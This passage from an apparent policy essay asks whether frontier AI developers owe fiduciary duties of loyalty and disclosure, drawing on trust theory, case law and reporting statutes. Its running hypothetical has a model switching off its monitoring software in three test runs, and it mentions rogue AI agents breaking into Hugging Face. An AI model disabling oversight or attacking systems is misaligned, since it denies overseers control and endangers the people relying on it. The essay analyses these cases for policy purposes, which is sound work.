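Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that an account based on commitments works for groups too. Companies can owe fiduciary duties even if philosophers haven't settled this question, as asset managers such as BlackRock already do. Hawley's other argument is harder for defenders of trusteeship to answer. She argued that people have no general duty to be reliable, so we need the language of trust to pick out the occasions when they must be, whereas we can simply require institutions, or at least public ones, to be reliable in the respects that matter to us. Frontier developers are private companies, but a legislature could still require them to report accurately, and the rule would work just as well whether or not anyone trusted them.

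### Deferring to an expert

Apart from questions of goodwill and commitments, the manager couldn't have judged the developer's tests even if she had seen them. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that in such a case it is rational for a layperson to believe an expert without having the evidence herself, as long as she has good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. If she tried to work everything out alone, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

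Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. The executive who approves a developer's safety report is probably in a similar position. She may never have seen the three runs, or may have seen only a line about them in someone else's summary.

Hardwig allowed that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. A developer always has a stake in its own safety report, so a cautious manager has a reason to doubt the report. She could ask an outside evaluator, but Hardwig would say this only adds another expert she depends on. She could suspend judgement, but she would still have to decide whether to buy a logging system.

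Hardwig thought that bias matters less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments. Companies could therefore reduce the need for trust by letting qualified outsiders examine the evidence. A manager who disbelieves the whole report still doesn't know about the three runs, so she depends on the developer for that knowledge just as much as if she believed the report.

### What people tell pollsters

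Surveys suggest that many people use AI without much trust in it or in the companies behind it. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59% of 5,410 American adults surveyed in August 2024 had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a separate survey of 1,013 AI experts, 55% felt the same way. Only about a third of the adults had ever used a chatbot, so many of the doubters had never tried the companies' best-known products.

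In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. While 66% used AI regularly, only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Even if everyone who was willing to trust AI also used it regularly, at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it, which suggests that people can rely on AI without trusting it.

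The two surveys asked about different things, since someone may trust a chatbot to translate a letter and distrust the company that made it. Both were done well before the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't show how it changed people's opinions. Neither measured trust in Baier's or Holton's sense. Pew mainly asked people to predict how companies will behave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is relying on someone and expecting them to come through, from affective trust, which adds the thought that they ought to and which, unlike predictive trust, can be betrayed.

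Hawley defines distrusting someone as believing that she has a commitment but not relying on her to meet it. We don't distrust a stranger for failing to bring us lunch, because he never committed to it. If the 59% were expressing distrust in this sense, they thought the companies had a responsibility and expected them to neglect it. That would be mild evidence that the public thinks the companies owe it something, though perhaps only honesty and care. But the answers could equally be pessimistic predictions from people who expect nothing from any company.

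The word "fiduciary" can also cause confusion in research on public opinion. Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, use it for the public's perception that an institution acts with integrity. On the theory they apply, people are more likely to accept a risky technology if they think the institution using it is competent and honest. Their example is the Los Angeles Police Department's predictive policing software, and they recommend openness about how such systems work. This is sensible advice, but a company could score well on perceived integrity because it has a good publicity department, whether or not it has a fiduciary duty in the sense that applies to the uncle.

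### A nephew who thinks his uncle is a crook

Even if most people have little confidence in AI companies, the companies could still be the public's trustees. Suppose the nephew, now seventeen, thinks his uncle is a crook and expects the money to be gone by his birthday. He reads every statement and checks the share prices himself. The uncle still owes him everything he owed before. If anything, the boy's suspicion makes the duty to produce accounts more useful to him.

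A beneficiary may also be too young to trust anyone, or not yet born. Baier thought that infants normally show a kind of trust by accepting food from their parents, but she described them as maximally vulnerable "whether or not they give trust". Some children have good reason not to trust their parents. A judgment of the New Zealand Court of Appeal records that the High Court had found a father in breach of fiduciary duties to his children because he abused them when they were young. Their fear of him would not have reduced those duties.

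Harding (2013), in *Trust and fiduciary law*, asks why people put trust at the core of fiduciary relationships when it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. He argues that these relationships are likely to involve a lot of personal trust, and that moral duties connected with trust help to justify fiduciary duties, but only contingently. He also thinks the law should support people who would rather deal with a fiduciary at a distance. For example, an heir may want her inheritance managed properly without having to form any opinion of the trustee. The hospital patient would probably like to deal with the developer in the same way.

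Distrust does weaken some arguments for trusteeship. American courts may find a fiduciary relationship from the facts of a case, and whether one party actually trusted the other can then matter. LSU Law Center's *Fiduciary Duty* quotes *Beach v. Wilton*, a 1910 Illinois case in which the court looked for "confidence reposed on one side" and the resulting superiority and influence on the other. A woman who confides in an AI assistant every evening might meet this description. Someone who tells a pollster that she has no confidence in AI companies probably doesn't, and the patient, who has never heard of the developer, certainly doesn't.

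Public suspicion doesn't weaken an argument based on vulnerability, like Goodin's. It may even strengthen Mitchell's argument, because if fiduciary duties make trust rational, low trust is a reason to impose them. But that is a reason for a legislature to create a duty and doesn't show that developers already have one.

### Asking to be trusted

The opposite case is a company that asks for trust through safety reports and public promises but doesn't get much. Baier observed that adults can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. They either trust the speaker already or should ask why they ought to. A developer therefore can't make the public trust it by publishing a report, though it may still take on an obligation by trying.

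On a commitments account, a developer can have obligations even to people who don't trust it. Suppose a developer publicly promises to report every test in which a model disables its monitoring, and half its readers don't believe it. If the developer then hides three such tests, it has broken its promise to the sceptics as well as the believers. The sceptics will be less surprised, and may have lost less if they kept their own logs, but they still have grounds for complaint. Clark (2024), in a thesis on trust in business, argues that an obligation arises when someone offers her own reliability to another person as a reason to act. A safety report often does this, since the developer hopes that hospitals will read it and buy the model.

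The obligation extends only as far as the trust that the developer invites. Baier imagined a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple while the parents are out because he thinks it would look better. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because they trusted him only to look after the child. A developer that publishes a safety report asks people to trust its account of its tests, so it should make that account accurate and correct it if later tests give a different result. It hasn't asked anyone to let it decide what is good for them, so the report gives it neither permission to do so nor a general duty to serve their interests. A company that promised to put safety ahead of revenue would invite much more trust, and people could reasonably hold it to more. If the promise was definite enough, it might amount to an implied undertaking of loyalty.

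Baier also thought that proper trust lets the trusted person refuse it or warn that it is misplaced. Suppose the developer learns that hospitals are treating its report as proof that the model can't switch off its monitoring. It could tell them that the tests don't show this and that they should keep their own logs. If it stays silent because the misunderstanding helps sales, it has accepted a kind of trust that it could easily have declined, and the manager would have a fair complaint even if every sentence in the report were true.

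The patient's position is different because she read no report and knew of no invitation. She trusts the hospital, and the hospital took the developer's word. The hospital owes her a duty to choose its software carefully, and the developer owes the hospital an honest report.

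## Can humanity and future people be beneficiaries?

The hospital patient never dealt with the developer, but she belongs to humanity, and OpenAI's Charter declares a fiduciary duty to humanity. If a company can owe loyalty to everyone, it can owe loyalty to her even if she has never heard of it. But loyalty means taking somebody's side, as the uncle takes his nephew's side against everyone else, including himself. That is hard to do for humanity, whose roughly eight billion living members want different things. A man waiting for a diagnosis may want a new model released this month, while a hospital clerk whose job it would replace may never want it released. People who will be born in 2150 can't tell anyone what they want.

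### Alberta's care homes

Johanna Darwish lived in a long-term care home in Alberta, Canada. The province had to pay for residents' medical care, but homes could charge residents for rooms and meals. When her son James prepared the tax returns for her estate, the local health authority told him that about two-thirds of her monthly charge had been for a "care component". He concluded that residents were paying for medical care that the province should have covered. In 2003 the province had raised the maximum charge, and residents alleged that the province knew homes were using the money to subsidise care.

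James Darwish and a non-profit group sued on behalf of about 12,500 residents, more than half of them aged 85 or older. They claimed, among other things, that Alberta was the residents' fiduciary when it set and administered the charge. One judge struck out this claim, and an appeal court restored it. All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada struck it out again in *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011), even though they had to assume at that stage that the residents' allegations were true.

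Chief Justice McLachlin set out what people must prove if their relationship isn't on the established list:

1. The alleged fiduciary undertook to act in their best interests.
2. They are a defined person or class, and are vulnerable to the fiduciary's control.
3. The fiduciary's use of its power could harm a legal interest of theirs, or a substantial practical one.

The vulnerability must also come from the relationship. The residents were frail because of age and illness, and Alberta had not caused that.

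The first requirement is especially hard for a government to meet. Someone who undertakes loyalty sets aside everyone else's interests in favour of the beneficiary's, at least on the matter at stake. But a government has to divide limited money between groups with equally good claims. If Alberta owed this loyalty to care-home residents, it might have to put their needs ahead of those of children waiting for surgery. McLachlin therefore held that a general obligation to the public can't count as an undertaking of loyalty, and wrote that "No fiduciary duty is owed to the public as a whole".

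She allowed for exceptions. A government can be a fiduciary when it acts as guardian for adults who can't look after themselves, and it owes a special duty to Aboriginal peoples over their land. The latter was the only duty to a whole group that Canadian courts had recognised. In other cases against a government, she required a specific interest that already fully belonged to the claimant, such as property. A general effect on people's well-being or security was not enough.

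ABlawg (2019), the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, reports that the trial judge dismissed all the residents' other claims in 2018 and that the residents lost their appeal. According to a later post (2020), the appeal judges accepted that the charges discriminated against residents but found the discrimination justified.

Humanity is a clearly defined class, but if a fiduciary owes its duty to everyone, the only interests left for it to give up are its own. That matters more for a company than for a province. When Alberta saves money on care homes, it can spend the money on other citizens, but when a developer makes money by launching early, most of it goes to its owners. A duty to everyone could therefore still require a developer to disregard its own profit, but it would help much less in choosing between people who want the model now and people who don't.

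### Davis on politicians as fiduciaries

Seth Davis, the critic of fiduciary theories of government, has pressed a similar objection against treating politicians as trustees. In *The Private Law State* (Davis, 2018), he repeats his earlier question of whether a congresswoman is a fiduciary for the people who voted for her, everyone in her district, or the whole American people. He thinks the question can be answered, but only with controversial political premises that the comparison with a trustee can't supply.

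His earlier article *The false promise of fiduciary government* (Davis, 2014) also argued that officials lack a single goal by which a judge could measure their work. A judge can ask whether the uncle invested prudently and took none of the money for himself, but has no comparable test for whether a congresswoman struck the right balance between farmers and commuters.

Davis found that American courts did best with narrow duties. Federal law makes it a crime to defraud people of an official's "honest services", and in applying this law, courts have described elected officials as fiduciaries of the electorate. Davis had little objection to its use against officials who enriched themselves. But prosecutors widened its use in the 1970s. An appeals court held that a governor of Maryland could be guilty for promoting legislation that helped his friends in the racetrack business, although prosecutors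 had not shown that he had any direct interest in it. Critics objected that ordinary political favours were becoming federal crimes. In 2010 the US Supreme Court limited the law to bribes and kickbacks.

The same division would help with AI developers. Suppose a manager hides the three runs because his bonus depends on the launch. A judge could find that he put himself first without deciding whose interests should have come first. But to rule on a claim that the company served patients at the expense of clerks, the judge would have to make the sort of political choice that worries Davis.

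Another of his examples concerns candour. The federal government manages money and land for American Indian tribes as their trustee. Trustees usually have to show beneficiaries the legal advice they took about running the trust. But when the Jicarilla Apache Nation sued the government for mismanaging its funds and asked to see such advice, the Supreme Court let the government withhold it in 2011, partly because the government has to represent many competing public interests. A developer that claimed to serve all humanity could use a similar excuse. It might tell the hospital that publishing the three runs would help patients but also criminals, and that it must consider everyone.

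### Loyalty to a purpose

A donor can set up a charitable trust to help people she can't name, because the trustees serve a purpose, such as running a school. *Fiduciary Governance* (Miller and Gold, 2015) builds a general theory on this, distinguishing fiduciaries who serve particular people from those who pursue an abstract purpose. Miller had previously defined the fiduciary relationship as one between persons, and the 2015 article calls accounts of that kind reasonable but too simple.

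Purposes can outlast any group of people. Miller and Gold cite the King's School in Canterbury, which a legal scholar traces to a charitable trust about 1,500 years old. Most private trusts have a time limit, but charities are exempt. If a charity's purpose becomes impossible, a court can substitute a similar one. For example, a nineteenth-century trust for old horses that had pulled fire engines and streetcars would need a new purpose once no such horses were left.

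Trustees whose purpose is to make AI safe for everyone don't have to find out what eight billion people want, just as a school's trustees don't have to consult pupils who will enrol in 2090. This removes much of the difficulty of treating humanity as a beneficiary. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both rely on this kind of arrangement.

But if humanity is part of a company's purpose and not its beneficiary, the public loses its rights. The people who benefit from a charitable trust generally can't demand anything from it, and a trust that donors meant for particular people doesn't qualify as charitable. The nephew can insist on seeing the accounts, but a child who hoped to attend the King's School can't. Likewise, the hospital patient would have no personal claim to hear about the three runs. Trustees can also be loyal to the same purpose and still disagree about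 what it requires. One might think safe AI requires a six-week delay, and another might think it requires getting ahead of a careless rival.

### Heirs who have not been born

Private trusts can provide for people who don't exist yet. Suppose the mother's will had given her son the income from the £200,000 for life and left the capital to his children. The boy is nine and has no children, but the uncle would still have to protect the capital for any he might have. If he bought only investments that paid a high income and steadily lost value, the boy would live well and his children would inherit little. If he bought only shares that paid no dividends, the boy would get no income.

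The uncle therefore owes both generations a duty of impartiality. The Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* provision, a typical American version, requires trustees to treat beneficiaries equitably in light of the trust's purposes and terms, including any sign that its creator wanted to favor someone. Pennsylvania's version, which Pocket Law's *Impartiality* reproduces, adds that beneficiaries need not receive equal treatment. Because unborn children can't defend their own interests, a court can appoint someone to represent them when those interests are at stake.

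In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss recalls proposing in 1984 that each generation holds the Earth's natural and cultural resources in trust for all generations and must pass them on in no worse condition. In her view, the living are both trustees and beneficiaries, so they may use the resources but not exhaust them.

A person can owe a duty like this to future people without knowing who they will be. Someone who leaves a bomb under a playground with a fifty-year timer endangers children who haven't been born, and being unable to name them is a poor excuse. But an uncle who is a trustee under a will has two advantages over a trustee for humanity. He knows which class of people he is protecting, and the will may specify whom to favour, while a trustee for humanity has no will to follow.

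### From a lake bed to the climate

American courts have held that the public can be the beneficiary of a trust, with the state as trustee. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railroad more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including much of Chicago's harbour, and repealed the grant four years later. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the US Supreme Court ruled for the state by four votes to three. It found that Illinois could not give up control of a whole harbour, because the state held the lake bed in trust for its people, who used the water for shipping and fishing.

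Joseph Sax, a law professor, revived the idea in a 1970 article, *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law*. He worried that small groups with a lot to gain could persuade officials to hand over resources that mattered a little to almost everyone, and he thought courts could use the doctrine to make officials justify such decisions. Frontier AI has a similar imbalance, because a few companies gain a great deal from a launch while millions each bear a small risk.

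In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015, alleging that it had promoted fossil fuels for decades while knowing they endangered the climate. The climate scientist James Hansen joined as guardian for future generations. A trial judge let the public trust claim proceed. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of the plaintiffs had suffered harm but ruled, by two votes to one, that judges couldn't design and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. The case ended in 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

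Sixteen young people in Montana had more success with a narrower request. In *Held v. Montana*, they challenged a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects such as coal mines. They won at trial in 2023 and in the state's Supreme Court in 2024. The judges relied on the state constitution's promise of a clean and healthful environment for "present and future generations", rather than on a trust. The court did not have to decide how much the living should sacrifice for the unborn, because the plaintiffs mainly needed officials to be allowed to consider the danger. A duty to assess AI risks honestly would be about as easy to apply, while a duty to choose the best pace of AI development would be closer to what the plaintiffs in *Juliana* asked for.

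These cases concern governments, and *Illinois Central* concerned property, which a developer's test results probably aren't. The developer also looks more like the railroad than the trustee. The doctrine would more naturally stop a government from giving away something that belongs to the public than make a private company loyal to the public.

### States as trustees for humanity

A larger theory treats governments as fiduciaries in everything they do. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2010) argued that human rights arise from a fiduciary relationship between a state or "statelike actor" and everyone subject to its power, whether or not they are citizens. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) developed this into an account of international law in which a state is both an agent for its own people and a trustee for humanity. They argue that a state therefore can't refuse asylum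 to refugees without a compelling reason, even though refugees never voted for its government.

The theory doesn't depend on consent. Criddle and Fox-Decent compare a state to a parent, whose child never agreed to the relationship. A state has authority because international law recognises it and entrusts it with power, and it must use that power for the people subject to it.

Davis replies that this brings humanity into the theory through moral philosophy, not fiduciary law. Company directors generally owe fiduciary duties to shareholders and not to everyone their company affects, so a state could be a loyal agent of its citizens alone. He also notes that some American courts have said parenthood doesn't automatically create a fiduciary relationship. His criticism is compatible with a moral duty to humanity, but supporters of that duty have to argue for it directly.

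Endicott (2018) argues in *The Public Trust* that the comparison with a trust fails even for a state's own citizens. If the beneficiaries of a private trust are all adults and agree, they can end it and divide the property, but the citizens of France can't do this with France. Police officers who arrest a murderer aren't acting as his trustees, although he is one of the people they serve. Endicott instead says that officials must serve the public good, which is the good of a community and not a pool of private interests. Officials do owe fiduciary duties to the agencies that employ them, so a museum curator may not rent out the galleries for his own profit. But the museum's interest is the public's, so it has no private interest to set aside.

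This last argument doesn't protect a developer from a duty of loyalty, because a developer has a private interest to set aside. The argument does add to the sceptics' worry that humanity can't instruct or dismiss a company. A developer whose models ran hospitals and power stations in fifty countries might start to resemble a "statelike actor", but no law has entrusted it with authority over those people. A supporter of Criddle and Fox-Decent could more easily conclude that governments, as the public's trustees, must supervise developers than that developers are trustees themselves.

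### A model released a year early

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding cancers. Releasing it to hospitals now, instead of after another year of safety tests, would save 20,000 patients. Early release would also add a one-in-a-million chance that criminals steal the model and use it to create a disease that nobody can eradicate. The disease would cut short 10 billion lives over the next century and 100 billion over the next thousand years.

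If the company counts only the next century, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, and early release looks better. If it counts the next thousand years, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, and waiting looks better. Over the longer period, the company should wait unless the added risk from early release is below one in five million. No test could measure a risk that small, so the answer depends on a guess about the risk and a choice about how far ahead to look.

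An impartial trustee could still rule out some ways of deciding. The managers couldn't count launch revenue as a reason, or favour today's patients because they have doctors and newspapers to speak for them. They also couldn't ignore later generations because people born in 2300 won't sue them, or pick the thousand-year figure because a delay suited their marketing plans. They would have to look for an option that served both groups, such as letting hospitals send scans to a closely guarded copy of the model. If that saved 18,000 of the patients and removed most of the risk of theft, it would probably be the fairest choice.

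If no such option existed, they couldn't decide by impartiality alone. Under the Illinois rule, a trustee looks to the purposes and terms of the trust, and humanity's trust has none. A careful trustee also wouldn't simply add up expected lives. The uncle shouldn't bet the grandchildren's whole inheritance to improve the boy's income, even at excellent odds, because they could never recover from losing it. That is a reason to give permanent harm extra weight, but it doesn't determine how much. Philosophers also disagree about whether people lose anything if a disaster prevents them from ever being born. The 20,000 patients could reasonably ask why they should die to reduce such a tiny risk.

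Two honest trustees could reach opposite decisions here, so the company shouldn't decide alone. An elected government may be no better at predicting the year 3000, but voters can remove it, and it can hear from patients, scientists and people it appoints to speak for later generations. It could do this in time only if the company told it about both the cancers and the risk.

### Who could enforce a duty to humanity

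Miller and Gold explain that American law traditionally relies on a state's attorney general to enforce charitable trusts, because these trusts have no beneficiaries who could sue. Trustees can also sue each other, as can people with a special interest in the charity, and many states now let donors sue too. One New York court thought that a donor would be more vigilant than an attorney general. Elon Musk sued OpenAI partly as a donor.

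| Possible enforcer | What it could act on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | A charity's purpose, as with OpenAI's nonprofit | Doesn't cover ordinary companies, and answers to one state |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | Directors' failure to balance profit against the public benefit | May profit from the breach |
| Members of the public in court | Personal injury, or a right that a constitution or statute gives them | Struggle to sue over a risk that everyone shares |
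| Representative for future people | Whatever a court or legislature allows | Rarely exists outside private trusts |
| Nobody | A company's moral promise | Only bad publicity and the company's conscience |

Attorneys general are the best of these, because they can act for people who don't know they are at risk. But the attorney general of Delaware answers to voters there, who don't include a patient in Kenya. Shareholders can sue more easily than patients, but those who wanted an early launch would be unlikely to sue over it. A legislature could fill some of the gaps by letting a regulator act for the public, as the oversight board does for investors when an auditor is careless.

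None of these enforcers could act on the three runs without first finding out about them.

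## Must a developer volunteer what it finds?

People who don't suspect that a test result exists depend on the developer to disclose it. Businesses dealing at arm's length are usually allowed to keep what they know to themselves, but fiduciaries must volunteer material facts. Companies covered by a reporting statute must report specified events to a specified office by a deadline.

### Tobacco at sunrise

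On 19 February 1815, a New Orleans merchant called Hector Organ went to buy 111 hogsheads of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw & Co. He had just heard privately that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. Francis Girault, a partner in the firm, asked whether there was any news that might raise the tobacco's value. The court record doesn't include a reply. Girault sold, the news came out, and the price rose by 30 to 50 per cent.

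In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), Chief Justice Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court that Organ "was not bound to communicate" what he knew. But neither side could say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other", and the Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had imposed on Laidlaw.

Marshall reasoned that a duty to speak would be hard to limit when both sides can get the information equally easily. A handbill announcing the peace was on the streets by eight that morning, so Girault could have learned of it by waiting a few hours, whereas a hospital could go years without learning about the three runs.

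In 1978 the legal scholar Anthony Kronman offered another reason for not requiring disclosure. He argued that people who spend money on finding things out should be able to profit from what they learn, or they will stop looking. A mining company that has surveyed a district may therefore buy a farm without mentioning the copper underneath. The argument fits the mining company, which will dig up the copper, better than it fits a developer that knows about a fault in its own product, because outsiders can guard against the fault only if they hear about it. Kronman's concern still applies to safety tests, though, since developers may run fewer of them if they have to disclose the results.

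### Saying half of it

The US Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a case about what companies tell investors. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and says nothing to his parents has made a pure omission, but if he tells them he had dessert, he has told a half-truth. The securities rule in that case covers only half-truths.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American case law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* says that a party to a business deal must take reasonable care to disclose a fact when:

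- the two sides have a fiduciary relationship or a similar relationship of trust;
- something it has already said would mislead without the fact;
- it learns something that makes an earlier statement untrue or misleading;
- the other side is mistaken about a fact basic to the deal and would reasonably expect to be told, because of their relationship, the customs of the trade or other circumstances.

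The Restatement's examples of basic facts include a termite infestation in a house. The arm's-length rule is therefore less harsh than it was in Organ's day, but most exceptions still depend on what the seller has said or what the buyer has misunderstood.

### Fiduciaries have to speak first

If an estate agent selling a house hears that a bidder would pay £20,000 more, she must tell the owner, even if the owner never asks. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that are material to the agent's duties, unless doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else.

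A trustee's duty is similar, but it allows for large groups. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* requires a trustee to keep "fairly representative" beneficiaries reasonably informed of significant developments, particularly material information they need to protect their interests. A trustee for 4,000 pensioners need not write to each of them about every change. This allowance would matter for a developer with millions of people to inform, although the developer would have to find somebody who represents them fairly.

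A doctor's duty to volunteer risks comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Jerry Canterbury had back surgery in 1959. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about one such operation in a hundred leads to paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and became paralysed from the waist down. He later recovered some movement but still needed crutches at the trial.

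The trial judge ruled against Canterbury without letting the jury decide. The appeals court reversed this and rejected the idea that a patient must ask about risks before a doctor has to mention them. Canterbury could hardly have asked about a risk he didn't know existed. The court likened him to a trusting dependant rather than a buyer in a shop, and described the doctor's task as "a duty to volunteer". The case established that duty, but Canterbury won nothing, because the jury at the second trial found for the surgeon and the hospital.

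The three runs put the hospital in the position of Canterbury, the patient. But Spence was Canterbury's doctor and had his trust. A developer owes the hospital the same duty to disclose only if one of the arguments for treating developers as fiduciaries succeeds.

### What the statutes require

Legislators can require disclosure without deciding whether developers hold their knowledge in trust. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. New York signed its RAISE Act in December and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for those reports. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

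| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same as California | Those posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after deciding, or having reason to believe, that an incident happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
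| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and New York both give a developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties in both states apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's legislature cut its penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In Europe, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

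The events that trigger a report matter more than the deadlines. The full text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury;
2. a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm;
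3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same list. So a model that escapes its developer's control and reads a hospital's records without hurting anyone might not trigger a report in either state.

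Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. The EU code, which requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, fits the break-in better. But most of the attacking agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI had never put on the market, and it is unclear how far the EU's rules cover such models.

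After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

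The public sees little of what companies report. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Instead, they require an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, which California's office must start producing in 2027 and New York's in 2028. California's legislators explained that incident reports might contain details that threaten public safety or hamper the response. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the name of a model that hospitals use.

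*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes SB 53 as a law meant to produce evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives officials ways to check their claims. According to the report, California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The three runs under each standard

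Suppose the developer has told the hospital nothing about monitoring. In an arm's-length sale, it could probably sell the model without mentioning the three runs. The hospital's best argument would be that working activity logs are as basic to a hospital as sound timber is to a house, and that it would reasonably expect to be told of a fault. A court might accept this, but would want to know what hospitals usually expect from software companies.

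However, if the developer's safety report says that the monitoring software performed well in testing, the report is a half-truth and the developer must correct it. The same duty applies if the developer wrote that sentence before it found the three runs and the hospital hasn't yet signed. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A careful lawyer could avoid both problems by deleting the sentence about monitoring.

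A fiduciary would have to tell the hospital about the three runs, and what it didn't know about them, before the hospital committed itself. Deleting a sentence wouldn't be enough. If it owed the duty to patients too, it would have to make sure that someone who could act for them knew about the runs. Telling the hospital and a health regulator would probably help the patient more than sending her a letter.

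It's unclear whether the state statutes require the managers to file a report. Nobody has died or been injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The exception for tests doesn't cover this case, because the company was testing ordinary office work and wasn't trying to provoke the model. But a model that openly switches off the software may not have deceived anyone, and the managers could reasonably doubt that three failures show a materially increased risk of killing more than 50 people. They could decide in good faith not to file a report, and even if they did file one, the hospital wouldn't hear about it.

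The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases the model in California. It could do this without mentioning the three runs if it had concluded that they posed no catastrophic risk.

The EU code comes closest to catching them. It requires every signatory to assess loss of control as a systemic risk and to send the AI Office a detailed report on a model before releasing it in Europe. That report must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, plus any others that materially help to explain the risk. Five examples chosen at random from the 1,000 runs would include one of the three only about 1.5% of the time, so disclosure would depend largely on the company's honesty in choosing the additional examples.

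So only the fiduciary standard, of the three, clearly requires the developer to tell the hospital about the runs before the hospital buys. The statutes are easier to enforce, because an attorney general can sue over a missed report without first proving that the developer is a trustee.

### The duty to find out

Managers who don't want to disclose a fact can try not to learn it. After the three runs, the developer's engineers might propose another 10,000. They would expect around 6 failures if the true failure rate is at the low end of the range, about 1 in 1,600, and about 87 if it is at the high end, 1 in 115. Because the extra tests would settle whether the problem is rare or common, a manager with a launch date might say there was no time to run them.

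A fiduciary who avoided learning what she should know would be in breach. The Restatement of Agency covers facts that an agent should know as well as facts she knows, and Lange also treats avoidable ignorance as a breach of the duty of care.

Company directors face a similar rule. In 2015 listeria in ice cream made by the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that managers had received reports of listeria in the factories for years but that the board had no committee, procedure or regular discussion for monitoring food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let his claim continue, holding that these allegations, if true, supported a claim that the directors had acted in bad faith. The directors owed this duty of oversight to the company, not to the people who ate its ice cream. But a frontier developer's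 board that had no way of hearing about the three runs would have a similar problem.

Ordinary tort law also requires some inquiry. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who developed asbestosis and mesothelioma after decades of handling asbestos. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products as thoroughly as the danger warrants. Sellers can therefore have a duty to look for dangers even if they owe no one a duty of loyalty. However, they usually pay damages for neglecting it only after someone is hurt, and courts are still working out when to treat software as a product.

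Reporting statutes work less well when a developer doesn't realise what it has found. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so it may never start for a company that never connects its evidence. RAISE is stricter, because its 72-hour deadline can also start when the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. That wording might cover a company in OpenAI's position in July 2026, whose staff had received several warnings before they recognised the break-in, if the incident met the threshold.

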